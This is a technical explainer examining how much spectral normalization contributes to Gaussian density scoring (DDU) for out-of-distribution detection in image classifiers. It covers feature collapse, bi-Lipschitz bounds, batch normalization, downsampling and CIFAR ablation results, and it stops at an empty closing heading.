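# How much spectral normalization improves Gaussian density scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs

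## The density score, the network and the question

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising that an input to a trained model comes from a different source than the model's training data. An image classifier trained on ten kinds of object will return one of those ten labels even for a photograph of a house number, so anyone relying on the label would want a warning that the image is unfamiliar. One family of detection methods uses values computed inside the network. Before the classifier assigns a label, a part of it called the feature extractor turns the image into a list of numbers, the feature vector. The Gaussian density method fits one Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution per class to the feature vectors of the training images. A new image counts as unfamiliar if the fitted density at its feature vector is low.

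*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known method of this kind, DDU. DDU trains the network with spectral normalization (SN), which rescales each layer's weights to keep the layer's largest singular value at or below a chosen cap. This value is the greatest factor by which the layer can stretch any vector. SN is meant to keep the network from mapping unfamiliar images onto the features of familiar ones. DDU detects unfamiliar images well, but it is much less clear that SN is the reason, since other parts of the method could produce the same success. Training the network without SN, with everything else unchanged, would test this.

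### Why confidence can be high on unfamiliar inputs

A classifier ends in a linear layer that gives each class k a score f_k(x), called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(k|x) = exp(f_k(x)) / Σ_r exp(f_r(x))

The class probabilities sum to one for any input, with no share reserved for "none of these", so the output only compares the known classes with one another. If an unfamiliar image happens to produce one logit well above the rest, the network assigns that class a probability close to one.

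*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that this must happen somewhere for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and set negative ones to zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions and is linear (plus a constant) inside each. If almost any input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, the ray αx eventually enters one region and never leaves it. From there on, every logit changes linearly with α, the logit with the largest slope exceeds the others by a growing margin, and the confidence tends to 1. The only condition is that no two classes have identical coefficients in that region.

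Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so an image cannot be scaled indefinitely along such a ray, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images. Their experiments suggest that this limit matters little. They scaled up random noise until a network trained on small photographs reached 99.9% confidence, then forced the resulting images back into the valid pixel range. The network's confidence stayed above 95% for 99.9% of them.

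The overconfidence is milder on ordinary photographs of unfamiliar things. The same network had a mean top confidence of 94.9% on test images of the kind it had learned, and 80.0% on house numbers. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports 97.98% and 84.22% for a more recent classifier on the same two sets. A detector can make some use of this drop, but confidence remains high on the unfamiliar images even though the predicted label cannot be right.

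A common refinement replaces the top probability with the softmax entropy, H = −Σ_k p(k|x) log p(k|x), which is zero when one class takes all the probability and largest when all classes share it equally. But entropy also rises for an ambiguous but familiar image, such as a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9, and Mukhoti and colleagues show why it need not be higher for an unfamiliar one. If we average the predictions of several networks trained separately on the same data, the entropy of the average is the mean entropy of the individual networks plus a measure of their disagreement. If an unfamiliar input and an ambiguous one have the same total, but the networks disagree more about the unfamiliar input, then their mean entropy must be lower on that input. At least one of the networks is therefore more certain about the unfamiliar input than about the ambiguous one, and a network trained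 on its own may behave the same way.

### Fitting the density and scoring an input

The Gaussian density score measures how common features like the input's are among the training data, while the softmax layer is still used to choose the label. Mukhoti and colleagues compute the score as follows.

1. Train the classifier as usual with cross-entropy, a loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class.
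2. Pass the training set through the finished network once and record the feature vector z of every image, taken from the last convolutional layer.
3. For each class c with n_c images out of N, compute the mean μ_c of its feature vectors, the covariance Σ_c = (1/(n_c − 1)) Σ_i (z_i − μ_c)(z_i − μ_c)ᵀ, and the frequency q(c) = n_c/N.
4. For a new input, compute z and evaluate q(z) = Σ_y q(z|y) q(y), where q(z|y) is the Gaussian density with mean μ_y and covariance Σ_y.

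Step 3 is Gaussian discriminant analysis (GDA). It needs no further gradient steps and no examples of unfamiliar images. With N training images, C classes and D feature dimensions, fitting takes on the order of ND² + CD³ operations, and scoring each new image takes on the order of CD². Implementations use log q(z) because densities in hundreds of dimensions are too small or too large for a computer to store directly. A low value indicates an unfamiliar input, and the cut-off can be set using the training images' densities.

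A toy example shows what the score can and cannot do. Each input consists of three numbers, and the feature extractor keeps the first two and drops the third, which is 0 in every training input. Class A has five training inputs, with features (−3, −1), (−3, 1), (−1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−2, 0). Their mean is (−2, 0), and the variance is 1 in each feature. Class B also has five, with features (1, −2), (1, 2), (3, −2), (3, 2) and (2, 0). Their mean is (2, 0), and the variance is 1 in the first feature and 4 in the second. The off-diagonal covariances are zero, and each class makes up half the training set. Suppose the trained softmax layer gives class B the probability 1/(1 + exp(−2z₁)), where z₁ is the first feature.

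For the features (2, 1), close to the centre of class B, the Gaussian of class A contributes ½ × 0.159 × e^(−8.5), which is next to nothing, and that of class B contributes ½ × 0.0796 × e^(−0.125) ≈ 0.035. Four inputs compare like this:

| Input | Features | Top softmax probability | Softmax entropy | Density q(z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar: (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1) | 98.2% | 0.090 | 0.035 |
| Familiar but ambiguous: (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | 50% | 0.693 | 0.016 |
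| Unfamiliar: (8, 0, 0) | (8, 0) | above 99.999% | 0.000002 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Unfamiliar: (2, 1, 50) | (2, 1) | 98.2% | 0.090 | 0.035 |

The lowest density among the ten training inputs is 0.0146, so 0.014 is a reasonable cut-off. It flags (8, 0, 0), whose density is about sixty million times lower than the familiar input's, even though the softmax layer gives this input the highest confidence in the table. It correctly passes the ambiguous input, which is hard to label but lies among the training data. However, it fails to flag (2, 1, 50), which is fifty units away from anything in the training set but has exactly the same density as a familiar input.

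### Feature collapse

The last row is a case of feature collapse, the mapping of unfamiliar inputs onto the same features as familiar ones. Once the third number is gone, nothing computed from z can recover it, so neither a better cut-off nor a more flexible density would help. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the same failure in a trained network. The inputs are points in a plane, and the two classes form two round clouds. An unconstrained network maps the whole plane onto a single line, and a marked point from an empty part of the plane lands on top of class data.

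Training encourages classifiers to do this because cross-entropy rewards only features that tell the training classes apart. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) describes how a classifier can therefore discard much of its input, including whatever would have distinguished an unfamiliar image. *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026) cites 2021 work by Pearce and colleagues for the view that overlapping features in the final layer harm softmax uncertainty more than overconfident extrapolation does. If that is right, the density score corrects the smaller problem, extrapolation, but is still subject to the larger one, overlap, unless something in the network prevents it.

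A poor detection result does not by itself show that features have collapsed, however, because it can also occur when the features are well separated but the Gaussian fits them badly. If unfamiliar inputs share features with familiar ones, their densities must overlap, but the supplement to *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2023) notes that densities can also overlap for other reasons. For instance, a Gaussian is symmetric about its mean, so two quite different feature vectors on opposite sides of a class can receive the same density.

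### Measuring detection

The usual measure of a detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting half. A perfect detector scores 100%, and random guessing scores 50%. In the table above, two familiar and two unfamiliar inputs make four pairs. The density score ranks the input (8, 0, 0) as more unfamiliar than both familiar inputs. It ranks the collapsed input as equal to one familiar input and less unfamiliar than the other, so the AUROC is 2.5 out of 4, or 62.5%. Softmax entropy gives 12.5%, well below chance. The AUROC requires no cut-off, which makes it convenient for comparing methods. Near the top of the scale, the distance from 100% is more informative, because a rise from 96% to 98% halves the share of pairs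 in the wrong order.

Most experiments on SN use four collections of small colour images. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of animals and vehicles, and CIFAR-100 has a hundred other classes of everyday things, both at 32 by 32 pixels. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) consists of digits cropped from photographs of house fronts. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, with 200 classes. Experimenters train on one of the two CIFAR sets and treat another collection as OOD.

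CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 usually count as a near-OOD pair because both contain centred photographs of objects and differ only in which objects they show. Pairs of either CIFAR set with Tiny-ImageNet also count as near. SVHN counts as far-OOD for both CIFAR sets because digits have little in common with frogs or trucks. However, Tiny-ImageNet also contains cats and frogs, so some of its images are barely OOD for CIFAR-10. Hein and colleagues removed the ImageNet classes similar to CIFAR-10 before they tested on ImageNet. "Far" also describes the content of the images, and a far-OOD set is not necessarily easier to detect. When Hein and colleagues used the top softmax probability of a CIFAR-10 network as the detector, the AUROC was 85.0% for SVHN and 85.6% for CIFAR-100.

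### DDU's ingredients and what a clean ablation requires

DDU combines three parts that an experimenter can separate: a residual network, SN and a Gaussian fit. A residual network is made of blocks with residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. The block therefore computes x + f(x) and can preserve its input even where f discards it. The standard example in this literature is Wide-ResNet-28-10, which has 28 layers that are ten times wider than in the basic design. SN is applied to the convolutional weights throughout training. The experimenter must choose its cap, the SN coefficient c. The supplement to *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* gives c = 3, found by cross-validation, for experiments on handwritten digits. The Gaussian fit uses a separate covariance matrix for each class.

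DDU also makes two smaller changes to the network. Where a residual block halves the resolution of the image, its shortcut has to shrink x as well. The standard design does this by using one pixel from every two-by-two patch, while DDU averages all four. DDU also replaces ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, with leaky ReLU, which multiplies them by 0.01. Both changes are meant to preserve information about the input, which is also the benefit claimed for SN.

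An ablation is an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributed, and each version compared is an arm. A clean ablation of SN trains two arms that differ only in SN. Both must use the same architecture, including the shortcuts and activation units, and the same training data, augmentation, number of epochs and learning-rate schedule. The arms learn different features, so each needs its own Gaussian fit, but the fitting procedure, the layer and the form of the covariance must match. Trying several values of c and keeping the best gives the SN arm more chances than the other. Training is random, so a difference of a point or less means little without repeated runs. Reporting test accuracy for both arms also helps, because SN could improve detection simply by producing a better classifier.

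The Gaussian fit is the easiest ingredient to isolate. It is done after training, so experimenters can score the same network by density and by softmax entropy and compare the results. Residual connections are the hardest to isolate, because a deep network without them often trains badly. Experimenters therefore tend to switch to another architecture, such as VGG, which has no residual connections but also differs in depth and width.

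Some of the comparisons that made the case for SN do not meet this standard. In the opening figure of their published paper, Mukhoti and colleagues compare two networks that have neither residual connections nor SN with a residual network that has SN. van Amersfoort and colleagues compare a VGG-19 without SN to a Wide-ResNet with it. Their AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rises from 49.8% to 95.9% with one output layer and from 87.6% to 95.8% with another. These gains are large, but because both comparisons change the architecture along with SN, their results can't be used to calculate how much of the improvement is due to SN.

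### The competing explanations

According to an explanation that DDU inherited from earlier work, SN and residual connections together make the feature extractor bi-Lipschitz, meaning that it neither shrinks nor stretches the distance between any two inputs by more than a fixed factor. Unfamiliar inputs would then stay away from familiar ones in feature space and so have low density. If this is right, removing SN should lower AUROC considerably, and networks that preserve distances better should also detect unfamiliar inputs better.

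The residual connections may instead be enough on their own. They already carry the input forward through the network, and SN's cap on stretching adds no obvious protection against shrinking. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) attributes most of the reduction in feature collapse to residual connections. If this is right, removing SN should barely change the AUROC, while removing the residual connections should lower it.

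Alternatively, ordinary training on a sufficiently varied task may already produce features in which unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones, and SN would then be just one more regularizer. If so, the benefit of SN should depend on the training schedule and the dataset, and have little relation to measured distances. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explores a related idea and tries to obtain this type of uncertainty estimate from existing classifiers without SN or retraining.

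Alternatively, DDU's advantage over softmax entropy may come mostly from the Gaussian fit. The features of any reasonable network could contain the necessary information, and the softmax layer could fail to use it. In that case, switching to the Gaussian density score should give most of the advantage even on a network trained without SN.

These explanations can each be partly true, and how much each contributes may differ between near-OOD and far-OOD pairs. SN might also help only in networks with residual connections. Its contribution would then depend on the architecture, and an ablation on a residual network would measure something different from one on a VGG.

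## Why spectral normalization is supposed to help

According to the bi-Lipschitz argument, SN and residual connections together limit how much the feature extractor can shrink the distance between two inputs. The proof takes only a few lines for a simple enough network, but the networks in DDU differ from that case in several ways, any one of which makes the proof fail.

### The bi-Lipschitz condition

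Mukhoti and colleagues write the condition as follows, where z₁ and z₂ are the feature vectors of two inputs x₁ and x₂:

K_L ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖z₁ − z₂‖ ≤ K_U ‖x₁ − x₂‖

The double bars mean Euclidean length, and K_L and K_U are positive constants that are the same for every pair of inputs. A map that satisfies the right-hand inequality is Lipschitz, and the smallest K_U that works is its Lipschitz constant. A map that satisfies both inequalities is bi-Lipschitz.

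The condition's lower bound is called sensitivity, and its upper bound is called smoothness. Sensitivity rules out feature collapse because it prevents two different inputs from sharing a feature vector. The toy extractor in the previous section lacks sensitivity. It gives the inputs (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 50) the same features even though they are 50 apart, so no positive K_L satisfies the lower bound. Without smoothness, a small change to an image could move its features a long way, which Mukhoti and colleagues expect to harm generalisation and robustness. Smoothness also matters to the density score, since the features of a new truck photograph should be close to those of the training trucks.

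### The proof for residual blocks

A residual block computes y = x + f(x), where f is the branch that the shortcut bypasses. Suppose that f has a Lipschitz constant of at most a, with a below 1. For two inputs, the outputs differ by

y₁ − y₂ = (x₁ − x₂) + (f(x₁) − f(x₂))

The second bracket has length at most a‖x₁ − x₂‖. At worst it points the same way as the first bracket and adds to it, or points the opposite way and cancels part of it. Therefore

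(1 − a)‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖y₁ − y₂‖ ≤ (1 + a)‖x₁ − x₂‖

Capping how much the branch can stretch distances therefore also limits how much the whole block can shrink them. SN is relevant to feature collapse only because of this limit, which requires the shortcut.

An appendix to *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (Smith, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the lower factor as 1/(1 + a), but a later proof in the same appendix gives 1 − a. The second is correct. With f(x) = −ax, the block multiplies every distance by exactly 1 − a, which is smaller than 1/(1 + a). For a = 0.5, 1 − a is 0.5 and 1/(1 + a) is 0.67.

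For a chain of blocks, the factors multiply. Wide-ResNet-28-10 has 12 residual blocks, and if we ignore everything else in the network, the bounds look like this:

| Lipschitz constant a of each branch | Greatest possible shrinking | Greatest possible stretching |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.5-fold | 3.1-fold |
| 0.5 | 4,096-fold | 130-fold |
| 0.9 | 10¹²-fold | 2,200-fold |

The bounds in the middle row are already very loose. Two images that start 10 units apart could end up anywhere between 0.0024 and about 1,300 units apart. Both extremes can occur in the same network if every branch subtracts half of one coordinate and adds half of another. The bounds in the first row are much tighter, but there each block can change its input only slightly, which leaves the network little room to learn a hard classification task. These are worst cases, and a trained network may stay well inside them, but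 the bounds don't guarantee that it will.

### Residual connections alone guarantee nothing

Mukhoti and colleagues give a different explanation, in which residual connections provide sensitivity by limiting how much the network can shrink distances, and SN provides smoothness. They therefore treat a Wide-ResNet without SN as a test of sensitivity alone.

A simple counterexample shows that this division cannot be mathematically right. If the branch computes f(x) = −x, the block outputs x − x = 0 for every input, so it collapses all inputs to a single point despite its residual connection. The branch's Lipschitz constant a is exactly 1, so the lower factor 1 − a is zero. Ordinary layers can compute this function when the branch's inputs are nonnegative, as they are after a ReLU. One convolution copies the inputs, the next ReLU leaves them unchanged, and a second convolution multiplies them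 by −1.

Training would never settle on complete collapse, because that would ruin the classifier, but partial collapse is a more realistic worry. A branch that computes f(x) = (0, 0, −x₃) erases the third coordinate and keeps the other two, as the toy extractor did. Cross-entropy does not penalise this if the third coordinate does not help tell the training classes apart. If a is capped at 0.5, a single block could at most halve that coordinate, turning the unfamiliar input (2, 1, 50) into (2, 1, 25). Twelve such blocks could still reduce the 50 to 0.012.

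The lower bound therefore requires both the shortcut and a bounded branch. Removing SN from a residual network removes the guarantee of sensitivity as well as the guarantee of smoothness. One can still defend a weaker version of Mukhoti and colleagues' claim. A residual block copies its input by default, and the branch has to learn to cancel that copy, whereas a plain layer has to learn to preserve its input. This difference could matter a great deal in practice, but it is a tendency of training that doesn't guarantee sensitivity.

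### How spectral normalization works

SN comes from image generation. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces images while another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues introduced SN in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) to stabilise the discriminator's training.

The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer with weight matrix W is its largest singular value, also called the spectral norm:

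σ(W) = max ‖Wh‖ / ‖h‖ over all nonzero vectors h

ReLU and leaky ReLU have a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the Lipschitz constant of a stack of layers is at most the product of their spectral norms. For a branch with two layers, each with its spectral norm capped at c, the Lipschitz constant a is at most c². The true value can be far below this bound, because the direction that one layer stretches most may not be the direction that the next layer stretches most.

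Computing all the singular values at every training step would be slow, so implementations estimate the largest one by power iteration.

1. Keep a vector u from one training step to the next, starting with a random one.
2. Compute v = Wᵀu / ‖Wᵀu‖, and then replace u with Wv / ‖Wv‖.
3. Take s = uᵀWv as the estimate of σ(W).
4. If s is greater than c, use (c/s)W in place of W. Otherwise leave W as it is.
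5. Carry out the training step with these weights.

Each pass through step 2 brings u and v closer to the singular vectors for the largest singular value. Mukhoti and colleagues make one pass per training step. This is usually enough because the weights change little between steps, so the stored u remains a good starting point.

Step 4 differs from the original rule. Miyato and colleagues always divide W by σ(W), which sets the spectral norm of every layer to 1 and enlarges the weights of any layer whose norm was below 1. The version used for uncertainty estimation rescales weights only when their spectral norm exceeds the coefficient. The software library probly, which includes an implementation of DDU, does the same.

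Suppose a layer's matrix W has 3 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so that σ(W) = 3, and let c = 2. If u starts with equal components along both axes, the first pass gives s = 2.86, and a second pass on the same matrix would give 2.998. After one pass, the rule multiplies W by 2/2.86 ≈ 0.70, which makes the singular values 2.10 and 0.70. The layer still exceeds its cap by about 5%, because the estimate can never be higher than the true value. The error shrinks during training.

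The other singular value, which matters more for the argument, fell from 1 to 0.70 because SN multiplies the whole matrix by a single number. SN never raises a small singular value, and it doesn't stop a layer from flattening a direction completely. It can oppose shrinking only indirectly, through the shortcut. Orthonormal regularization, an alternative that Miyato and colleagues discuss, would oppose shrinking directly because it drives all the singular values towards 1.

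Convolutions need one more approximation. A 1×1 convolution multiplies the channel values at each pixel by the same matrix, so the procedure above applies directly. A 3×3 convolution uses each pixel in up to nine outputs, so the norm of its kernel doesn't determine how far it can stretch an image. Miyato and colleagues flatten the kernel into a matrix and take the spectral norm of that. For a single-channel kernel whose nine weights are all 1/3, the flattened matrix has a norm of 1, but the kernel triples every value away from the border of a uniform image. Mukhoti and colleagues use a different approximation for their 3×3 convolutions. Van Amersfoort and colleagues use one from the same source and describe it as a lower bound on the exact method. A layer's true spectral norm can therefore be higher than the estimate and somewhat exceed the nominal cap.

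### A coefficient of 3 is too large for the proof

The proof requires a < 1. Mukhoti and colleagues report a spectral normalization coefficient of c = 3 for Dirty-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits of which half are deliberately ambiguous. For the CIFAR networks, their supplement lists the optimiser, learning-rate schedule and 350 epochs of training, but not the coefficient. The best guess is 3, which van Amersfoort and colleagues used for a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 and which is also the default in probly. Smith and colleagues put the usual range in this line of work at 3 to 6.

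With c = 3, the two convolutions in a Wide-ResNet branch allow a to be as large as 9. The lower factor 1 − a is then −8, which makes the lower bound trivial because distances are never negative. The cap also allows the branch f(x) = −x, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The upper bound still holds, but a factor of 10 per block multiplies to 10¹² over twelve blocks. The convolutions alone guarantee a positive lower bound only if c is below 1, and a = 0.5 requires a c of about 0.71.

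Lightning UQ Box's *Source code for lightning_uq_box.uq_methods.deterministic_uncertainty_estimation*, a public implementation of van Amersfoort and colleagues' method, sets the spectral normalization coefficient to 0.95 by default and gives 0 to 1 as the proper range. That range agrees with the proof but excludes the value of 3 used in the original experiments.

The larger value is meant to preserve accuracy. Van Amersfoort and colleagues chose the lowest coefficient that did not noticeably reduce it. Smith and colleagues trained Wide-ResNets on CIFAR-10 with several coefficients and measured a test accuracy of 94.54% at 0.9, 95.75% at 3 and 95.49% without SN. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, a smaller network reached 90.64%, 92.46% and 92.16% at the same three settings. A cap strict enough for the proof therefore lowered accuracy by roughly one or two points, while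 a cap of 3 did not lower it. This is convenient for users of DDU, but a cap of 3 may constrain the network rather little, since it acts only on layers whose estimated norm would otherwise have risen above 3.

### Batch normalization

DDU applies SN to the convolutions, but convolutions are not the only layers that stretch. Batch normalization standardises each channel with the mean and variance of its values over a batch of images, and then applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

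x_out = γ (x − mean) / √variance + β

The Lipschitz constant of a batch normalization layer is the largest ratio |γ| / √variance among its channels. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained 15 Wide-ResNets without spectral normalization and found constants of up to about 12. The ratio was above 1 in 95% of the individual channels.

In the standard Wide-ResNet block, each of the two convolutions follows a batch-normalization layer. If both batch-normalization layers had a Lipschitz constant of 12 and both convolutions were at a cap of 3, the bound on the branch would be 12 × 3 × 12 × 3 = 1,296. This example is only illustrative, since SN might change the batch-normalization layers too, but it shows that even c = 0.9 would not ensure a < 1 while batch normalization is unconstrained.

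Batch normalization also undoes part of what SN does. If we halve the weights of a convolution that feeds into a batch-normalization layer, the convolution's output and the standard deviation of that output both halve. The batch-normalization layer divides one by the other, so its result does not change. The first convolution in each Wide-ResNet branch feeds into such a layer. Capping its weights may change the course of training, but it does not limit the functions that the branch can compute. To that extent, SN would be acting as a regularizer, which is one of the rival explanations for its benefit.

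van Amersfoort and colleagues deal with the problem by extending SN to batch normalization: they divide γ by the layer's constant, scaled by the chosen cap. This bounds the stretching of the whole network, although at a cap of 3 it still gives no lower bound. Smith and colleagues tried to hold batch normalization below 1 inside the branches and found such networks difficult to train. They moved it out of the branches and placed it between the blocks, which makes the proof easier to apply but also makes their networks different from DDU's.

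### Downsampling

Changing the coefficient would not remove the last obstacle. Smith and colleagues prove that no map from n dimensions to fewer than n can be bi-Lipschitz. A bi-Lipschitz map is continuous, has a continuous inverse, and never sends two different inputs to the same output. A classical theorem of topology rules out such a map when the output has fewer dimensions than the input. A CIFAR image consists of 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 numbers, and the feature vector of van Amersfoort and colleagues' Wide-ResNet has 640, so the complete feature extractor cannot be bi-Lipschitz, whatever its weights.

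Smith and colleagues also give a more concrete argument. Around any image there are at least 3,072 − 640 = 2,432 independent directions in which a tiny step leaves the features unchanged to first order. A step of length ε in such a direction moves the features by roughly ε². If we take C/ε of these steps, chosen so that they don't cancel out, the image moves by about C and the features by only about Cε. Smaller steps bring the change in the features as close to zero as we like, while the image still moves by about C.

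The published DDU paper cites Smith and colleagues to support the view that SN leads to bi-Lipschitzness, but their theorem rules this out for networks with fewer features than pixels. van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that downsampling operations are not bi-Lipschitz. They also mention reversible networks, which avoid downsampling and can guarantee bi-Lipschitzness but need much more memory and can be hard to train.

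The theorem concerns the whole of pixel space, nearly all of which looks like noise, so a network might collapse some strange pairs of images and still keep ordinary photographs apart. To try to explain how, Smith and colleagues treat a downsampling layer as an operation at full resolution followed by decimation, which keeps, say, every second pixel in each direction. Decimation loses fine detail, but it preserves coarse structure if a blur first removes the detail that the smaller grid cannot represent. After two such steps, a 32×32 image has become an 8×8 grid, which can hold only the lowest quarter of the original range of frequencies in each direction. The network could therefore at best preserve the distance between blurred versions of two images.

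They then prove a lower bound for these blurred distances, with the same factor of 1 − a per block. The proof again requires a to be below 1. It also requires low frequencies to dominate the difference between the two images, meaning that the lowest band contains more of the difference's spectrum than any other band of the same width. This matters because a ReLU spreads a signal's spectrum. If most of the spectrum starts in the low band, spreading can only reduce the share there, so the branch cannot add much to the low frequencies or cancel much of them. Low frequencies must also dominate the difference at every later layer, which the proof does not ensure.

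In practice, the condition often fails. On CIFAR-10, 66% of the input images met it, but only 19% of the feature maps did at one early layer of a network with c = 3. Yet the branches reduced blurred distances for every pair of CIFAR-10 images that Smith and colleagues tested, at every coefficient and also without SN. This suggests that trained residual networks may preserve coarse distances between natural images for reasons other than the cap, which weakens the case for SN but supports the broader idea.

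Smith and colleagues also searched deliberately for collapse. Their search starts from a photograph and takes many small random steps, removing from each the component that would change the distance in feature space. They moved CIFAR-10 images about 4.5 units in pixel space while the features moved 0.89 units at c = 0.9, 0.75 at c = 3 and 0.67 without SN. This is the order expected from the bi-Lipschitz argument, but the differences are small, and a network with larger features overall would score higher without being more sensitive. In theory, low-frequency changes should have been the hardest to make without moving the features, but they were the easiest, with a feature movement of 0.55 at c = 3. The theory's prediction held only after Smith and colleagues added a blur after every residual block, which enforced the missing condition but greatly reduced accuracy.

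### DDU's changes to the network

Mukhoti and colleagues modify the standard residual network by using average pooling on the shortcut and leaky ReLU. Both changes relate to the obstacles above. A block that halves the resolution computes g(x) + f(x) instead of x + f(x). In the standard design, g is a 1×1 convolution with a stride of 2, so it uses only one pixel from each 2×2 patch, and changing the other three doesn't affect the shortcut's output.

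With DDU's average pooling, changing any one of the four pixels by 1 changes the average by 0.25. Different patches can still collapse to the same value. For example, a patch with 1s on one diagonal and 0s on the other has the same average as its mirror image. But averaging loses mostly fine detail, whereas the standard shortcut discards three quarters of the pixels. Average pooling fits well with Smith and colleagues' analysis, and they use a similar blurring operation on their own shortcuts. A downsampling block usually has to increase the number of channels as well. The implementation in probly does this with an ordinary 1×1 convolution after the pooling, so its shortcut is still not a plain copy. In the proof, the 1 in 1 − a represents the exact copy that the shortcut passes on, which a learned convolution does not guarantee.

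Leaky ReLU shrinks distances by a factor of at most 100, whereas ReLU can shrink them to zero. Inside a residual branch, this difference doesn't affect the proof, which uses only the branch's upper Lipschitz constant, because both activations have an upper Lipschitz constant of 1. The difference matters more where no shortcut bypasses the activation, as in the classic ResNet design, which applies an activation after each addition. Even there, leaky ReLU may preserve very little of the original distance, because each of several activations in a row can shrink it a hundredfold.

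### From pixel distances to densities

Even a valid guarantee would be much weaker than the density score needs. In the ideal case of twelve blocks with a = 0.5 and no other layers, if images of the same class are at most s apart in pixel distance, their features can be up to about 130s apart. If an unfamiliar image is at pixel distance d from the nearest image in that class, its features can be as close as d/4,096 to the class's features. The bound therefore guarantees that the unfamiliar features are further from the class's features than those are from one another only if d is more than 3¹² = 531,441 times s.

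No real class of images meets this requirement. With pixel values between 0 and 1, two CIFAR images can be at most √3,072 ≈ 55 units apart, so s would have to be below about 0.0001. Changing a single colour value by one step on the usual 256-level scale moves an image by about 0.004, so the class would have to consist of copies of one image.

Pixel distance is also a poor measure of familiarity. The pixel-by-pixel average of many photographs is a blur that resembles none of them, yet its root-mean-square distance from them is smaller by a factor of √2 than the root-mean-square distance between two photographs drawn at random. A network that preserved pixel distances perfectly would place this unfamiliar image in the middle of the familiar ones. Van Amersfoort and colleagues accept that distance in input space means less for images, which is why they use a feature extractor. A good extractor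 has to distort pixel distances so that two very different pictures of a frog end up close together.

The density score also does not need distances to be preserved. If we multiply all feature vectors by the same invertible matrix, even one that shrinks some directions a thousandfold and stretches others, the class means and covariances change along with the features. The log density of every input then shifts by the same constant, so the ranking of the inputs and the AUROC stay the same. The score depends on how far an input lies from a class relative to the spread of that class in the same direction. Information becomes unusable only if the features lose a direction completely or shrink it until noise swamps it.

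What remains of the argument is an informal version. SN may limit how strongly the branches can override the shortcuts, and more of the input may then survive to the final layer, including details that happen to distinguish unfamiliar images. Nothing guarantees this at c = 3, but it is a reasonable hypothesis and it makes a prediction that experimenters can check. In a network without residual connections, each block computes f(x) alone. A cap on f limits stretching and leaves shrinking entirely free, so SN has no way to protect against collapse. SN should therefore raise AUROC more in networks with residual connections than in networks without them:

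(AUROC with SN − AUROC without SN, residual) > (AUROC with SN − AUROC without SN, plain)

If SN is only a useful regularizer, there is no particular reason for the two gains to differ. The bi-Lipschitz argument also implies that the coefficient should matter. The benefit should be clearest below 1, where the proof for a single block begins to apply, and small or absent at the looser values most experimenters use.

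## The original ablation on Wide-ResNet

Mukhoti and colleagues trained Wide-ResNet-28-10 with and without SN on CIFAR-10 and, separately, on CIFAR-100, averaging each result over 25 runs. Both arms have residual connections, so this is a much better test of SN than the opening figure of their paper. They describe SN's effect on the density score as "minimal", which fits some of the results but not others. SN may also not have been the only difference between the arms.

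### Splitting the gain

DDU differs from an ordinary softmax baseline in its score and its training, so we can get from the baseline to DDU in two steps. The first replaces softmax entropy with the density score and keeps the network without SN. The second adds SN and refits the Gaussians. The table gives AUROC in percent and the gains in percentage points.

| Trained on | OOD set | Softmax entropy, no SN | Density score, no SN | Density score, SN | Gain from the density score | Further gain from SN |
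|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 94.44 | 96.08 | 97.86 | +1.64 | +1.78 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.39 | 90.94 | 91.34 | +1.55 | +0.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 88.42 | 90.62 | 91.07 | +2.20 | +0.45 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 77.42 | 87.54 | 87.53 | +10.12 | −0.01 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | 81.53 | 78.13 | 83.13 | −3.40 | +5.00 |

For the two near-OOD pairs with CIFAR-10 as the training set, the density score provides about four fifths of the total improvement. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the density score and SN contribute about equally. For CIFAR-100 against SVHN, the density score provides all of the improvement, which is very large. In the last row, unlike in the others, the density score without SN does worse than softmax entropy, but adding SN makes it better than softmax entropy.

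The benefit of SN doesn't depend consistently on whether the OOD data is near or far. When the model is trained on CIFAR-10, SN helps most on the far pair. With CIFAR-100, it helps a great deal on the near pair but doesn't help on the far one.

How the gain splits between SN and the density score also depends on which is added first. If we add SN first and keep softmax entropy as the score, SN adds 7.95 points for CIFAR-100 against SVHN, and switching to the density score then adds only 2.16. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, SN loses 0.39 points and the density score adds 3.81. Both orders are valid, but the order in the table measures how much SN improves the density score.

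### Is the effect minimal?

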